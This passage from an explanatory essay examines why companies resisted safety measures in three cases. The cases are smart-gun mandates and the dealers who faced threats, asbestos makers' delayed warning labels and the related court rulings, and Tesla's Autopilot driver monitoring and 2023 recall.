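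A start-up that sells no ordinary handguns has no existing sales to lose in New Jersey, and might gain a market with few competitors. But it needs dealers, and dealers depend on customers who buy ordinary guns.

### The dealers who tried to sell the iP1

In 2014 two dealers, Oak Tree in California and Engage Armament in Maryland, planned to stock the iP1. Andy Raymond, who co-owned the Maryland shop, supported gun rights and hoped to reach people who didn't want an ordinary gun at home because of their children. Both shops soon received a flood of angry calls and messages about the New Jersey law, according to MPR News' *A New Jersey law that's kept smart guns off shelves nationwide* (2014). Raymond also received death threats and quickly dropped the plan. The gun-rights site Bearing Arms (2014) reported that he had thought the California shop had already triggered the law, in which case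 his own sales would have made no difference to New Jersey.

A Second Amendment advocate who agreed to sell a smart gun lost customers. "I'd rather be shot by the thing than sell it again," he said later, in WHYY's *That time a Second Amendment advocate agreed to sell a 'smart gun'*.

The callers had good reason to think the law might take effect. In May 2014 the Brady Campaign, a gun-control group, sued to make New Jersey's attorney general recognise the iP1 as a personalised handgun. In November he concluded that it didn't meet the legal definition, according to NRA-ILA's *N.J. Attorney General Rejects Brady Campaign Bid to Trigger Handgun Ban* (2014). The iP1 therefore didn't bring the law into effect, but nobody could have been sure of that when Raymond was deciding whether to sell it.

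His sale would have hurt mainly gun buyers in another state, who gained nothing from it. Opponents of a mandate threatened his business so that the sale would hurt him too. That gave him a strong reason to refuse, even if he had no fear of regulation himself.

### Gun-rights groups' objections

The NRA says it has never opposed smart guns, only laws that require them. Its magazine argued that a mandate would be a "massive gun ban", because every handgun then on the market would become illegal to sell (America's 1st Freedom's *Will A New Armatix Smart Gun Trigger The Old New Jersey Mandate?* (2016)). That was nearly accurate for New Jersey, although the law didn't take away guns that people already owned. The magazine also cited bills from Massachusetts legislators in 2013 and 2014 that would have required the technology in handguns nationwide.

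Gun-rights groups also worry that a smart gun may not fire when its owner needs it to save their life. In *Smith & Wesson's Faustian Bargain, Part I*, Kopel (2000) mocked the exception for police in the Smith & Wesson agreement, saying that officers would keep reliable firearms while ordinary people went without. New Jersey's law had a similar exception, which would end only if a commission found smart guns suitable for police work. This shows that the legislature wasn't ready to depend on smart guns for its own officers, though it doesn't prove the guns were unreliable.

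Some opponents called the iP1 a Trojan horse for laws that would use the technology to identify gun owners, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Death threats stop gun store from selling 'smart' gun*.

Some supporters of stricter gun laws had doubts too. The Violence Policy Center worried that smart guns would attract first-time buyers and put more guns into homes. Health groups had made a similar argument against Reynolds's Premier cigarette.

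### How one policy can lead to another

Outside New Jersey, opponents had to guess whether a voluntary smart gun would lead to a mandate. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the law professor Volokh (2003) examines when someone who likes policy A, or doesn't mind it, should oppose it because it makes other people more likely to adopt policy B. He describes several ways this can happen, most of which don't require A and B to be logically connected.

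Adopting one policy can make another cheaper or less risky. Volokh's example is about street cameras, but his proportions can be applied to smart guns. Suppose 60% of voters would support a smart-gun mandate if the guns worked, 20% want smart guns on sale but oppose a mandate, and 20% want neither. If three in ten of the mandate's potential supporters doubt that the guns work, the mandate gets only 42% of the vote. Once a voluntary model proves reliable, it gets 60%. Voters who want smart guns to be optional may therefore do better to keep them off the market. The mechanism fits smart guns well because requiring a technology that nobody sells would amount to banning handguns. New Jersey's legislature made its mandate conditional on a working model.

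A policy can also change how many people are on each side. In another of Volokh's examples, half the public owns guns, and 80% of owners and 25% of non-owners oppose a handgun ban, so 52.5% of the public opposes it. If restrictions reduce ownership to 40%, opposition falls to 47% and the ban can pass. A voluntary smart gun should have the opposite effect. If it raised ownership to 60%, as Raymond would have liked, and the new owners came to think like the old ones, opposition would rise to 58%. This gave gun-rights groups one reason to welcome the iP1.

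Volokh uses the term "political momentum" for the way victories can make a movement look stronger than legislators had thought. This is the best explanation for the reaction to Smith & Wesson. The company's signature suggested that the industry could be beaten, and HUD tried to use it to win over other gunmakers. The boycott then showed those gunmakers that signing might hurt their sales. Some supporters of gun control also cared about momentum, and Volokh quotes a New York Times editorial that openly valued it above the details of gun legislation.

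Small changes may add up because nobody thinks any one of them is worth a fight. Smith & Wesson's early trigger locks may be an example, since they don't seem to have caused a comparable backlash. The iP1 is a counterexample, because one pistol in a Maryland shop led to death threats. Volokh suggests that advocacy groups exist partly to prevent such gradual change by warning people about small steps.

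People may also take a new policy as evidence that a stricter one would be right. Volokh's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* quotes Charles Krauthammer, a columnist who supported banning guns, describing the assault weapons ban as a symbolic step that would prepare the public for confiscation. His remark shows that some supporters of gun control hoped for this effect, but it doesn't show that smart guns would have produced it.

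Volokh's remaining relevant mechanism is that some voters dislike a law but dislike seeing people break it even more, so they support tougher penalties once it exists. This could have happened with the dealers' code, but there is no rule to break if smart guns are voluntary.

New Jersey's legislature had already voted for the mandate, so it could take effect without any of these mechanisms. The dealers therefore faced a more definite risk than the voters Volokh describes.

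Volokh uses the term "slippery slope inefficiency" for cases where people block a policy they would otherwise accept because they fear it will lead to another. He suggests that a constitutional right to own guns could reduce this inefficiency, since people who trust the courts to stop a ban have less reason to fight smaller measures. The U.S. Supreme Court recognised such a right in 2008, but Raymond received death threats in 2014. Gun owners may have doubted that the right would protect their access to ordinary handguns once smart ones were available.

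### The manufacturers' own reasons

Less evidence exists about why manufacturers refused. In a statement published by NRA-ILA (2000), one rival of Smith & Wesson objected that the government's proposed code could be read as requiring a company that developed an internal lock to fit it to every existing handgun, even those made by others. Smith & Wesson's own agreement left that clause out. The rival also complained that both documents required dealers to set up a fund that would encourage lawsuits. These objections concern the cost of fixing old guns and liability as much as precedent.

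Smith & Wesson's later experience supports the fear that safety efforts will be used as an admission of fault. In 2018 a man used a stolen Smith & Wesson pistol to shoot 15 people in Toronto, killing two. Victims and their families sued the company for selling the gun without smart-gun technology. They cited its patents and its unkept promise in 2000 to use the technology. A judge refused to let the case proceed as a class action, saying that the 2000 agreement might be good public policy but wasn't evidence of negligent design.

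In June 2025 Ontario's Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that the agreement gave "some minimal evidence" for the claim, which was enough at that stage, according to NRA-ILA's *Smith & Wesson’s Clinton-Era Agreement Resurrected in Canadian Lawsuit* (2025). The court treated the company's earlier commitment as a sign that the technology was feasible and the danger foreseeable (Lenczner Slaght's *Ontario Court of Appeal Certifies Negligence Class Action Against Gun Manufacturer* (2025)). The Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear Smith & Wesson's appeal in June 2026 (*Smith & Wesson Corp. v. Samantha Price, et al* (2026)). No court has yet decided whether the company was negligent.

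A lawyer for another gunmaker might conclude that never promising a fix is safer. But liability also gave Smith & Wesson a reason to accept the changes, since it signed to escape lawsuits. That reason became much weaker in 2005, when Congress gave gunmakers broad protection from lawsuits over crimes committed with their products.

### After New Jersey changed its law

Weinberg eventually offered to repeal the 2002 mandate if the NRA stopped obstructing smart guns, but said she got no answer, according to Free Market Shooter. She also proposed requiring every New Jersey gun shop to stock at least one model, arguing that customers would then have no reason to punish a particular dealer.

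In July 2019 New Jersey replaced the mandate. The new law set up a commission to approve personalised handguns and required gun shops to sell them, but let shops keep selling ordinary handguns (LegiScan, *NJ S101*, 2019). The old mandate had never taken effect, according to *Smart Guns in New Jersey*, a summary of the law by the gun-control group Giffords.

In 2023 Biofire, a Colorado start-up, began taking orders for a handgun that recognises its owner's fingerprint or face, at about $1,500. Its arrival after the repeal of New Jersey's 2002 law is consistent with that law having been the main obstacle, but does not prove it. The technology had also improved by then, and the gun came from a newcomer with no ordinary handgun business to protect. New Jersey had also replaced the 2002 mandate with a milder one, so opponents of government requirements still had something to resist. The gun also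 cost much more than many ordinary handguns, which would limit its sales even if nobody feared a mandate.

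## Warning labels on asbestos products

A warning label costs almost nothing, whereas a smart gun costs so much more than an ordinary handgun that price is always a possible reason for rejecting it. A few printed lines on packages of asbestos insulation could have told workers that the dust might scar their lungs. Johns-Manville, the world's largest asbestos mining company, added those lines in 1964, about three decades after it learned of the disease. When sick workers sued, the makers raised many defences, but the leading appeal rulings don't mention the price of a label among them. Company letters and testimony suggest that the makers feared losing sales and paying compensation, though the makers said they hadn't known that insulation work was dangerous.

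### What the makers knew

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that doesn't burn. Inhaled fibres stay in the lungs and slowly scar them. This scarring, called asbestosis, usually appears 10 to 25 years or more after first exposure. The fibres can also cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen.

In 1924 a British doctor described asbestosis in a woman who had woven asbestos for 20 years. By the mid-1930s doctors generally accepted the danger, and in 1938 the U.S. Public Health Service urged textile factories to take precautions, according to the federal appeal ruling in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (Wisdom, 1973). Johns-Manville later admitted that by the early 1930s it knew of asbestosis among workers who mined, milled and processed raw fibre. From 1937 a research foundation the company belonged to also sent it monthly digests of medical articles, at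 least eleven of them on the hazards of asbestos (Clifford, 1986, *Fischer v. Johns-Manville Corp*).

Evidence about insulation workers, who fitted finished products to pipes and boilers, was thinner. Doctors reported cases among them as early as 1934. But a 1945 survey of Navy shipyards found only three, and its authors called the work "relatively safe". About 95% of the men in the survey had done the job for less than ten years, too short a time for the disease to show. Irving Selikoff, a New York doctor, later X-rayed 1,117 insulation workers and published the results in 1965:

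| Years since first exposure | Workers with abnormal X-rays |
|---|---|
| Under 10 | 10% |
| 10–19 | 44% |
| 20–29 | 73% |
| 30–39 | 87% |
| 40 or more | 94% |

The 1945 authors had themselves cautioned that steady work in heavy dust would have produced many more cases, and they recommended ventilation and respirators.

### The first labels and the people they missed

On its 1964 label, Johns-Manville told users that inhaling asbestos "in excessive quantities over long periods of time may be harmful". It advised them to avoid breathing the dust and to wear approved respirators where ventilation was poor. Two other makers, Fibreboard and Ruberoid, adopted much the same wording in 1966.

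Clarence Borel began installing insulation in Texas in 1936. He testified that he blew dust out of his nostrils by the handful at the end of a day. He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his colleagues believed that it dissolved in the lungs. Doctors diagnosed him with asbestosis in 1969, and he died before his case against six insulation makers came to trial. The jury set the damages at $79,436, and the appeals court upheld the verdict.

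Three of the six makers had never warned anyone. Judge Wisdom found the other three companies' labels inadequate because they didn't mention cancer or death. He called the advice to avoid breathing the dust "black humor", since insulation workers had no way to follow it. The labels might also have reached only the contractors who bought the packages. In any case, Borel's disease was irreversible by the time the labels appeared.

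Other people never saw a package. Edward Janssens breathed asbestos dust on Navy ships between 1942 and 1951 and learned he had asbestosis in 1978. The government made no systematic effort to warn doctors until April 1978, when it announced an advisory to all 400,000 American physicians, according to *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States*.

### Lost sales

The most direct evidence about the delay comes from Kenneth Smith, who joined Johns-Manville in 1944 and was its medical director until 1966. In a 1976 deposition, he said he had recommended warning labels around 1952 or earlier. According to Judge Zehmer (1984) in the Florida appeal ruling *Johns-Manville Sales Corp. v. Janssens*, the company rejected the idea because labels would have reduced sales. Smith also said he had told officers and lawyers that he had no doubt some of the products were making other companies' workers ill.

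If Smith was right, this was a clear case of reluctance to admit hazards. But he was recalling events from more than 20 years earlier, and the ruling cites no memo from the time of the decision. Johns-Manville said Smith was an alcoholic under psychiatric care and that it had dismissed him for this reason. Its lawyers could have raised this when they questioned him in 1976 but chose not to.

His account is plausible because the company had little to gain in court from a label in 1952. Wisdom wrote in 1973 that applying strict liability to occupational disease was a new question, so executives two decades earlier had little reason to expect such claims to succeed. Any claims would also have come years later, while lost sales would have begun at once. At 5% interest, a $1 million claim due in 25 years is worth about $295,000 today, so even a small drop in sales could have outweighed the claims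 the company expected to avoid.

### Compensation claims

Other documents concern claims by the industry's own employees. In November 1933 Johns-Manville's board authorised its president to settle such claims. The next month its managers met their counterparts from Raybestos-Manhattan, another large asbestos company, and agreed to continue "our past policy of keeping this matter confidential".

In 1934 Vandiver Brown, Johns-Manville's top lawyer, asked a researcher to restore passages to a report on textile workers, including one that described asbestosis as milder than silicosis, the lung disease caused by silica dust. New Jersey's legislature was considering whether to let workers claim compensation for asbestosis, and the asbestos companies wanted the report to help them oppose the change. According to the letters, one of the companies' main defences against negligence suits was that medical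 knowledge had been insufficient until very recently. A warning label would have weakened that defence in later cases, much as Liggett's palladium cigarette would have undercut its denials.

The best-known letters date from October 1935. The editor of the trade magazine *Asbestos* wrote to Sumner Simpson, the president of Raybestos-Manhattan, who had earlier asked her not to publish articles on asbestosis. She suggested a positive article about the industry's efforts to reduce the risk. Simpson forwarded her letter to Brown, commenting that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Brown agreed that asbestosis should get as little publicity as possible. He added that any article should use American data, which showed milder disease than English and South African data. In 1941 Brown told Simpson that he expected the editor to leave out a review of a book linking asbestos to lung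 disease.

Judge Pressler (1984), in an earlier appeal in *Fischer v. Johns-Manville Corp*, called these letters "perhaps most damning of all". They are good evidence that the two companies wanted silence, but weaker evidence of why. The editor mentioned only "certain obvious reasons" for Simpson's earlier requests. Given Brown's letters of the year before, fear of claims is the most likely reason, though the companies may also have worried that bad publicity would hurt sales. The letters also concern a magazine rather than warning labels, and even the 1941 letter came about a decade before the date Smith gave for his proposal.

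A report Smith wrote in the 1940s doesn't clearly fit any of these motives. It described a policy of not telling employees when their X-rays showed asbestosis. The stated aims were to let them "live and work in peace" and to let the company benefit from their experience, but the policy would also have delayed their claims.

### Doubt about the danger to insulation workers

In Borel's case the makers argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers until about 1968. Johns-Manville relied on the shipyard survey again when Janssens sued. It also cited a 1947 guideline from a body of industrial hygienists, which set a limit of five million dust particles per cubic foot of air. The company said Janssens had never worked in dustier air than that, and that nobody had shown the limit was too high until Selikoff did in 1964.

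Some of this doubt was genuine. Zehmer accepted that doctors had disagreed from the 1920s to the 1960s about how much dust was dangerous, although they agreed that long, unprotected exposure was likely to cause disease. But the six makers Borel sued were partly responsible for their own uncertainty, because none had tested how its products affected insulation workers or checked whether the dust those workers breathed exceeded the limit.

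Evidence from inside Johns-Manville also weakens the argument as it applies to the 1950s. C. L. Sheckler, who had run its occupational health programme, testified that before 1964 he hadn't known of disease among people who installed asbestos insulation. Janssens's lawyers replied that Sheckler had reported such cases to his predecessor between 1954 and 1957. An insulation worker sued the company in 1957.

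Doubt about whether ordinary exposures were harmful can explain why the makers didn't print a strong warning, but not why they printed none. The 1964 label warned only that too much dust over a long time might be harmful. Johns-Manville admitted having known by the early 1940s that excessive exposure was dangerous to industrial workers, so it could have printed the same warning then.

Johns-Manville told the Florida jury that it had added labels immediately after Selikoff's findings, before anyone else in the industry, and that this proved its good faith. Yet in October 1964 it went along with a trade association's plan to hire a public relations representative to counter those findings. Self-interest could also explain the timing of the labels, since leaving off a label protects sales only while customers can't learn about the danger elsewhere, and Selikoff had made the danger public.

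### How the courts answered

Wisdom rejected the makers' defence for two reasons. Asbestosis is cumulative, so even the dust Borel breathed in 1968 could have made him worse. The makers' own expert witness had also agreed that the danger of asbestosis was common knowledge in the 1930s, and manufacturers have a legal duty to know what an expert would know and to test their products. The makers had also argued that the danger was obvious, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that nobody could have foreseen it.

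Zehmer added that a maker has a duty to warn once a reasonable person would want to know about the risk before deciding whether to take it, even if the maker isn't certain of the danger. He upheld $750,000 in punitive damages for Janssens, on top of about $1.1 million in compensation for him and his wife. The jury in Borel, by contrast, had found none of the six makers grossly negligent and two of them not negligent at all, though it held all six strictly liable.

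The dispute over what makers could have known continued from case to case. A federal trial judge in Texas tried to apply the findings against the six makers in the Borel case to later lawsuits, but the Fifth Circuit appeals court reversed him in *Hardy v. Johns-Manville Sales Corporation* (1982). Also in 1982, New Jersey's highest court barred makers from arguing that the danger had been undiscoverable, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1983).

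Under the New Jersey rule, a plaintiff seeking compensation no longer has to prove what the maker knew, so an old warning label adds little to the case. In principle, this removes much of a maker's fear that a warning will be treated as an admission. But punitive damages still depend on what the company knew, and the state's judges came to think the rule went too far, as a note from New Jersey Courts explains. The rule's critics had some evidence that the older defence could succeed on its merits. Schachtman Law's *Tort Law's Sleight of Hand* describes a trial in which the plaintiff gave up the rule's benefit, the jury heard the full history and the manufacturer won.

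### How a warning can protect its maker

A warning can also help protect the company that prints it from liability. In 1967 a Texas court ruled against a woman who had read the instructions for a Procter & Gamble home hair treatment and ignored several of them. Under the assumption of risk defense, a manufacturer may also escape strict liability if an injured user knew of a danger, understood how serious it was, and still faced it voluntarily and unreasonably. The asbestos makers tried this defense against Borel, but without an adequate warning they couldn't show that he had understood the danger.

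A firm that prints a mild warning gives up some legal protection to save sales. Vague wording scares off fewer buyers, but an injured user can more easily say that they didn't know the product could kill them. A firm that expects lawsuits has reason to warn too much instead. Givelber quotes a researcher, Steven Garber, who reports concerns that liability leads companies to print so many detailed warnings that people miss the important ones.

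From January 1966, Congress required every cigarette pack to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". This label replaced a tougher one the Federal Trade Commission had planned, which would have mentioned death from cancer. Cigarette companies could then cite the label in court to argue that smokers had assumed the risk.

That argument helped Liggett when the family of Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey smoker who died of lung cancer, sued the company. In 1988 a jury found that Liggett should have warned smokers before 1966. But it also found Cipollone 80% responsible because she had knowingly taken the risk, so her estate received nothing. Her husband won $400,000 on a separate claim about the company's promises. Cipollone had smoked since the 1940s, so the printed caution can't have been the only way she knew of the risk.

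The defence that a warned user accepted the risk suits cigarettes better than asbestos. Many smokers keep buying cigarettes after they learn of the danger, partly because they are addicted, so the makers lose fewer sales by warning them. An insulation worker who reads a label may have to choose between breathing the dust and losing his job, which makes it harder to argue that he accepted the risk freely.

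### Voluntary and mandatory warnings

A firm that adds a warning on its own may lose customers to competitors whose similar products carry none. If the law requires the same warning from everyone, those customers have no reason to switch, but the firm still loses people who give up the product altogether.

Suppose an insulation maker earns $10 million a year. If it alone adds a warning label, it loses 20% of its sales to competitors and another 5% to buyers who switch to other materials. The label saves $1.5 million in future claims in the first year but adds $1 million in past liability, because plaintiffs cite it as an admission. If the label is compulsory, it adds only $200,000 in past liability, because the maker can say it was obeying the law.

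| | Future claims avoided | Profit lost on sales | Added past liability | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm labels alone | $1.5 million | $2.5 million | $1 million | −$2 million |
| All must label, few substitutes | $1.5 million | $0.5 million | $0.2 million | +$0.8 million |
| All must label, good substitutes | $1.5 million | $3 million | $0.2 million | −$1.7 million |

In the second row, the firm should support a compulsory label even though it would refuse to add one on its own. In the third row, the firm should oppose a compulsory label because it shifts 30% of sales to other materials.

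Cigarette makers could print a compulsory warning without conceding that smoking causes disease. In a lawsuit answer that Givelber found in a 1987 company memo, Reynolds maintained that this had "not been scientifically established", even though its packs carried the government's warning. That position would have been harder to defend if the company had written the same warning itself.

In March 1972, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) held hearings on compulsory asbestos labels. A Johns-Manville vice president predicted that the proposed labels would "destroy large amounts of the industry", according to Cry Wolf Project, a website that collects industry statements against regulation. Another executive objected to "unnecessarily frightening labels" (Cry Wolf Project). Johns-Manville had already been printing its own label for eight years, so it was presumably objecting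 to the stronger wording. Both men had reason to exaggerate to a regulator, but Johns-Manville stopped making asbestos thermal insulation that same year, which suggests that customers could use other materials.

A voluntary warning lets a firm choose its own words and may help prevent a stricter rule. It can also show good faith, as Johns-Manville claimed in Florida. Some AI companies publicly warn about their own technology even though no law requires it.

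A mandate protects a firm best when it also stops courts from demanding more. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that the cigarette law, as Congress revised it in 1969, blocked claims that later advertising should have carried stronger warnings. This is pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. Smokers could still sue for fraud.

Warning labels didn't protect Union Carbide from being sued over its asbestos. The company began printing its own warning on asbestos bags in 1968 and switched to OSHA's wording in 1972. The new label stated that the dust "may cause serious bodily harm" but didn't mention cancer. In 2011 the widow of a man who had handled the company's asbestos during 40 years at an adhesives factory sued it, according to *NJ Supreme Court Enhances Workplace Safety and Adopts an Updated Standard*.

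## Tesla's limits on driver assistance

Tesla can change cars it has already sold by sending them new software over a wireless connection, whereas the warning label Johns-Manville added in 1964 couldn't help a man who had been breathing asbestos dust since 1936. In 2017 federal investigators recommended that cars with driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot check more reliably that drivers are watching the road, and that these systems work only on the kinds of road they were designed for. Tesla strengthened the checks but didn't confine Autopilot to those roads. Its reasons are harder to establish than Liggett's, because the evidence consists mainly of Tesla's own public statements.

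### What Autopilot does

Autopilot combines cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows down behind other cars, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Engineers call this Level 2 automation, which means the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. People do this badly because their attention wanders when the car seems to be driving well without them.

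Driver monitoring checks whether the driver is still paying attention. Early versions of Autopilot measured the slight twisting force that a driver's hands put on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected no force for long enough, the car displayed a message, then sounded a chime, then a louder one. If the driver still didn't respond, the car stopped in its lane with its hazard lights flashing. A camera pointed at the driver's face is a more direct check, since a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a phone.

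Tesla's manual said that Autosteer was for highways with entrance and exit ramps and no cross traffic. To enforce that limit, the car would have to check its position on a map and block Autosteer everywhere else. Tesla instead relied on drivers to follow the manual.

### The 2017 recommendations

Joshua Brown died in May 2016 when his Tesla hit a truck crossing a Florida highway. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of his 41-minute trip, but a sensor detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds in total. He could have had up to 10 seconds to see the truck, yet neither he nor the car braked. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but can't give carmakers orders, published these findings in 2017.

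It concluded that force on the steering wheel was a poor measure of attention, and that drivers would go on misusing such systems unless the cars enforced the systems' limits. It recommended that makers of Level 2 cars find better ways to detect and alert an inattentive driver, and confine each system to the conditions they had designed it for. Each maker could choose its own method and would still define those conditions, so Tesla could have followed the advice and kept most of its control over its designs.

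Restricting Autosteer by road also looked cheap, because the cars already had most of what this required. Autopilot used GPS and map data to identify the type of road. On one of the roads Brown took that day, the software limited the car to 5 mph over the speed limit. On the highway where he died, which the software classed as "preferred", it would have allowed 90 mph. Tesla could have used the same data to disable Autosteer on both roads.

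Tesla had already sent every car an update in September 2016 that gave the first warning sooner and, after three warnings, disabled Autosteer for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. But a driver following another car at more than 45 mph could still go three minutes without touching the wheel. A United Nations rule then about to take effect in Europe called for a warning after 15 seconds. In January 2017 NHTSA, the vehicle regulator, closed its own inquiry into the Florida crash without finding a defect, which gave Tesla some official support for thinking that Autopilot was good enough.

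BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Audi and Volvo also sold cars in 2017 that relied on the steering wheel to monitor drivers. But Volkswagen, Nissan and BMW explained to the NTSB how their systems kept drivers engaged, and the board accepted their answers, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla to Face Fresh Autopilot Scrutiny After Company Snubs NTSB*. By early 2020 General Motors and Subaru were using infrared cameras to track drivers' heads and eyes. Tesla still hadn't sent a formal reply, though most companies send one within 90 days and Tesla was in regular contact with the board's crash investigators. In October 2021 the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, complained to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that four years had passed without a response, according to Krisher's (2021) *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*. Tesla may have been silent because it didn't want outsiders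 involved in its designs, or because it saw no point in answering a body that couldn't compel it.

### The 2023 recall

NHTSA opened a new investigation in August 2021, after a series of crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit parked emergency vehicles. The results appear in NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). Its staff reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly on. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla had struck something in its path, and 14 people had died. For 109 of these crashes, the staff could work out how long an attentive driver would have had to see the hazard:

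| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5–10 seconds | 40 |
| 2–5 seconds | 42 |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 |

The drivers crashed even though they had met the requirements of Tesla's monitoring system. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak monitoring with such a permissive driver-assistance system.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars. The remedy was new software, so owners didn't have to take their cars anywhere. It enlarged the warnings on some models and added checks just after a driver turned Autopilot on and near traffic lights or stop signs away from highways. Drivers could still turn on Autosteer away from highways, but those who kept ignoring warnings lost the use of Autopilot for a week. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla wrote that it didn't agree with the regulator's analysis and was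 acting "in the interest of resolving" the investigation.

By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). GM's plastic key insert, by contrast, reached about 430 people.

It is less clear whether the new software worked. In a May 2024 letter, *Information Request ID RQ24009*, NHTSA told Tesla that 20 cars with the new software had already crashed in the same ways as before. NHTSA had counted 216 such crashes in the year to August 2023, or about 18 a month, so 20 in under five months could be an improvement. But the later count was preliminary, cars had received the software at different times, and NHTSA still needed mileage figures from Tesla to compare the rates.

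When NHTSA's engineers covered the camera inside the car, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The remedy also included a simpler way of turning Autopilot on, which made it more obvious when Autosteer had shut off, but this was optional on cars already sold. Owners had to find it in a menu and could turn it off again, even while driving. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, said Tesla had tried "the least possible remedy", according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion since.

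### Tesla's case for leaving the choice to drivers

The day before it filed the recall, Tesla posted a long defence of Autopilot online, which it later republished as *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2024). Tesla was answering the Washington Post, which had counted at least eight fatal or serious crashes on roads where Autopilot couldn't reliably operate (Hope, *Tesla Issues Response Defending Autopilot*, 2023). It said its customers were "far safer by having the choice to decide" when to use the system, and that it would be "morally indefensible" not to offer such technology more widely.

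On its face, this principle protects the driver's control over the car, not Tesla's control over the design. But Tesla didn't apply it consistently. Autopilot wouldn't start unless the driver had fastened the seat belt, and it held the car to 45 mph where it couldn't detect a speed limit. Tesla was willing to overrule drivers when it had chosen the limit itself. That could be because it feared losing control over the design, or because it judged each limit on its merits. The post doesn't explain why Tesla monitors drivers through both the steering wheel and a camera, so it doesn't show whether design control affected that choice.

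Tesla's internal documents may contain better evidence. In its 2024 letter, NHTSA asked for every document, including drafts, related to Tesla's decision to file the recall. The public may not get to see them, however, as Tesla had earlier asked the regulator to keep an entire submission about Autopilot confidential.

Tesla based its argument on crash statistics. In the last quarter of 2022 it recorded one crash for every 4.85 million miles that customers drove with Autopilot, and one for every 1.40 million miles they drove without it. The national average in 2021 was one for every 652,000 miles.

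The comparison with the national average is unfair because Tesla counts fewer kinds of crash. It mostly learns of a crash when an airbag, seat-belt tensioner or similar device fires, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. If the national figure covers all police-reported crashes, counting only those in which airbags deployed would change it to one crash every 3.6 million miles. Cars using Autopilot would then travel about a third farther between crashes than the national average, rather than more than seven times as far. This correction is probably too large because belt tensioners can fire when airbags don't. Tesla also misses some severe crashes, for example when the impact breaks the car's antenna.

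Comparing Teslas with and without Autopilot mostly avoids this problem but favors Autopilot, because drivers are supposed to use it on highways. Highways have no junctions or pedestrians and therefore fewer crashes per mile, whoever is steering. Research on partial automation more generally found no benefit. Homendy said in a 2026 speech, *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, found in 2024 that cars with such systems didn't crash less often and concluded that the systems mainly offer convenience.

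Tesla's figures, even if right, compared driving with Autopilot to driving without it. They didn't show whether Autopilot would be safer with the safeguards the NTSB had recommended. The figures would matter to that question only if stricter safeguards annoyed drivers so much that they stopped using the system. If Autopilot made driving several times safer, losing those users could cause more deaths than the safeguards prevented. Tesla may have believed this, in which case its disagreement with the NTSB was sincere and about safety. But the argument depends on a large benefit that the insurers' research didn't find.

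### Convenience, false alarms and hardware

Many people want Autopilot because it lets them relax, which is harder in a car that demands their attention every few seconds. A fix like this makes S negative in the comparison of gains and losses, because it makes the product less attractive even to buyers who already know the risks. The loss of convenience can therefore explain Tesla's reluctance, even if the company has no wish to hide a hazard.

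False alarms make this worse. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, a page from its manual, warns that the monitoring system may alert drivers who are paying attention and miss some who aren't. A stricter setting catches more inattentive drivers but also raises more false alarms. Automatic braking involves a similar trade-off. In July 2026, NHTSA closed a four-year inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026).

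Hardware also limited what Tesla could fix with a software update. The recall covered cars from as early as 2012, some of which have no camera facing the driver, so Tesla varied the remedy according to each car's hardware. Installing cameras in older cars would have required a service centre visit for each one, and the cost would have been closer to that of GM's ignition switch repairs than to that of an update.

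Stricter monitoring might also achieve less than its supporters hope. Homendy described another 2024 study, by the insurers' institute and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which drivers learned the pattern of the warnings and did other things between them. The problem also extends beyond Tesla. In early 2024 two Fords in hands-free mode hit stationary cars, and three people died.

These explanations work better for driver monitoring than for restricting Autopilot by road. A map can be wrong about a road, but using one doesn't subject attentive drivers to needless alerts, and the cars needed no new sensor for it. Other carmakers with similar systems often limit where drivers can use them, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Washington Post Challenges Tesla on Autopilot*. The most likely reasons for not restricting Autopilot by road are therefore convenience and Tesla's belief in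 the system's benefits, perhaps along with a wish to keep regulators out of its designs.

### "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

Changing a product's name requires no sensors and causes no false alarms. Tesla sold Autopilot alongside a more capable package called Full Self-Driving, which can also handle city streets. Despite its name, that package is still Level 2, so the driver has to supervise it. According to Kelley Blue Book, Tesla confirmed this to California's regulator and said it didn't expect improvements that would shift responsibility for driving to the car.

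NHTSA objected in 2024 that the name "Autopilot" suggests the driver isn't in control. It noted that other companies generally prefer words such as "assist" or "team". California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, had already brought a case against Tesla for misleading advertising. Tesla argued in its defence that the department had known about the names for years, according to Electrek (2026).

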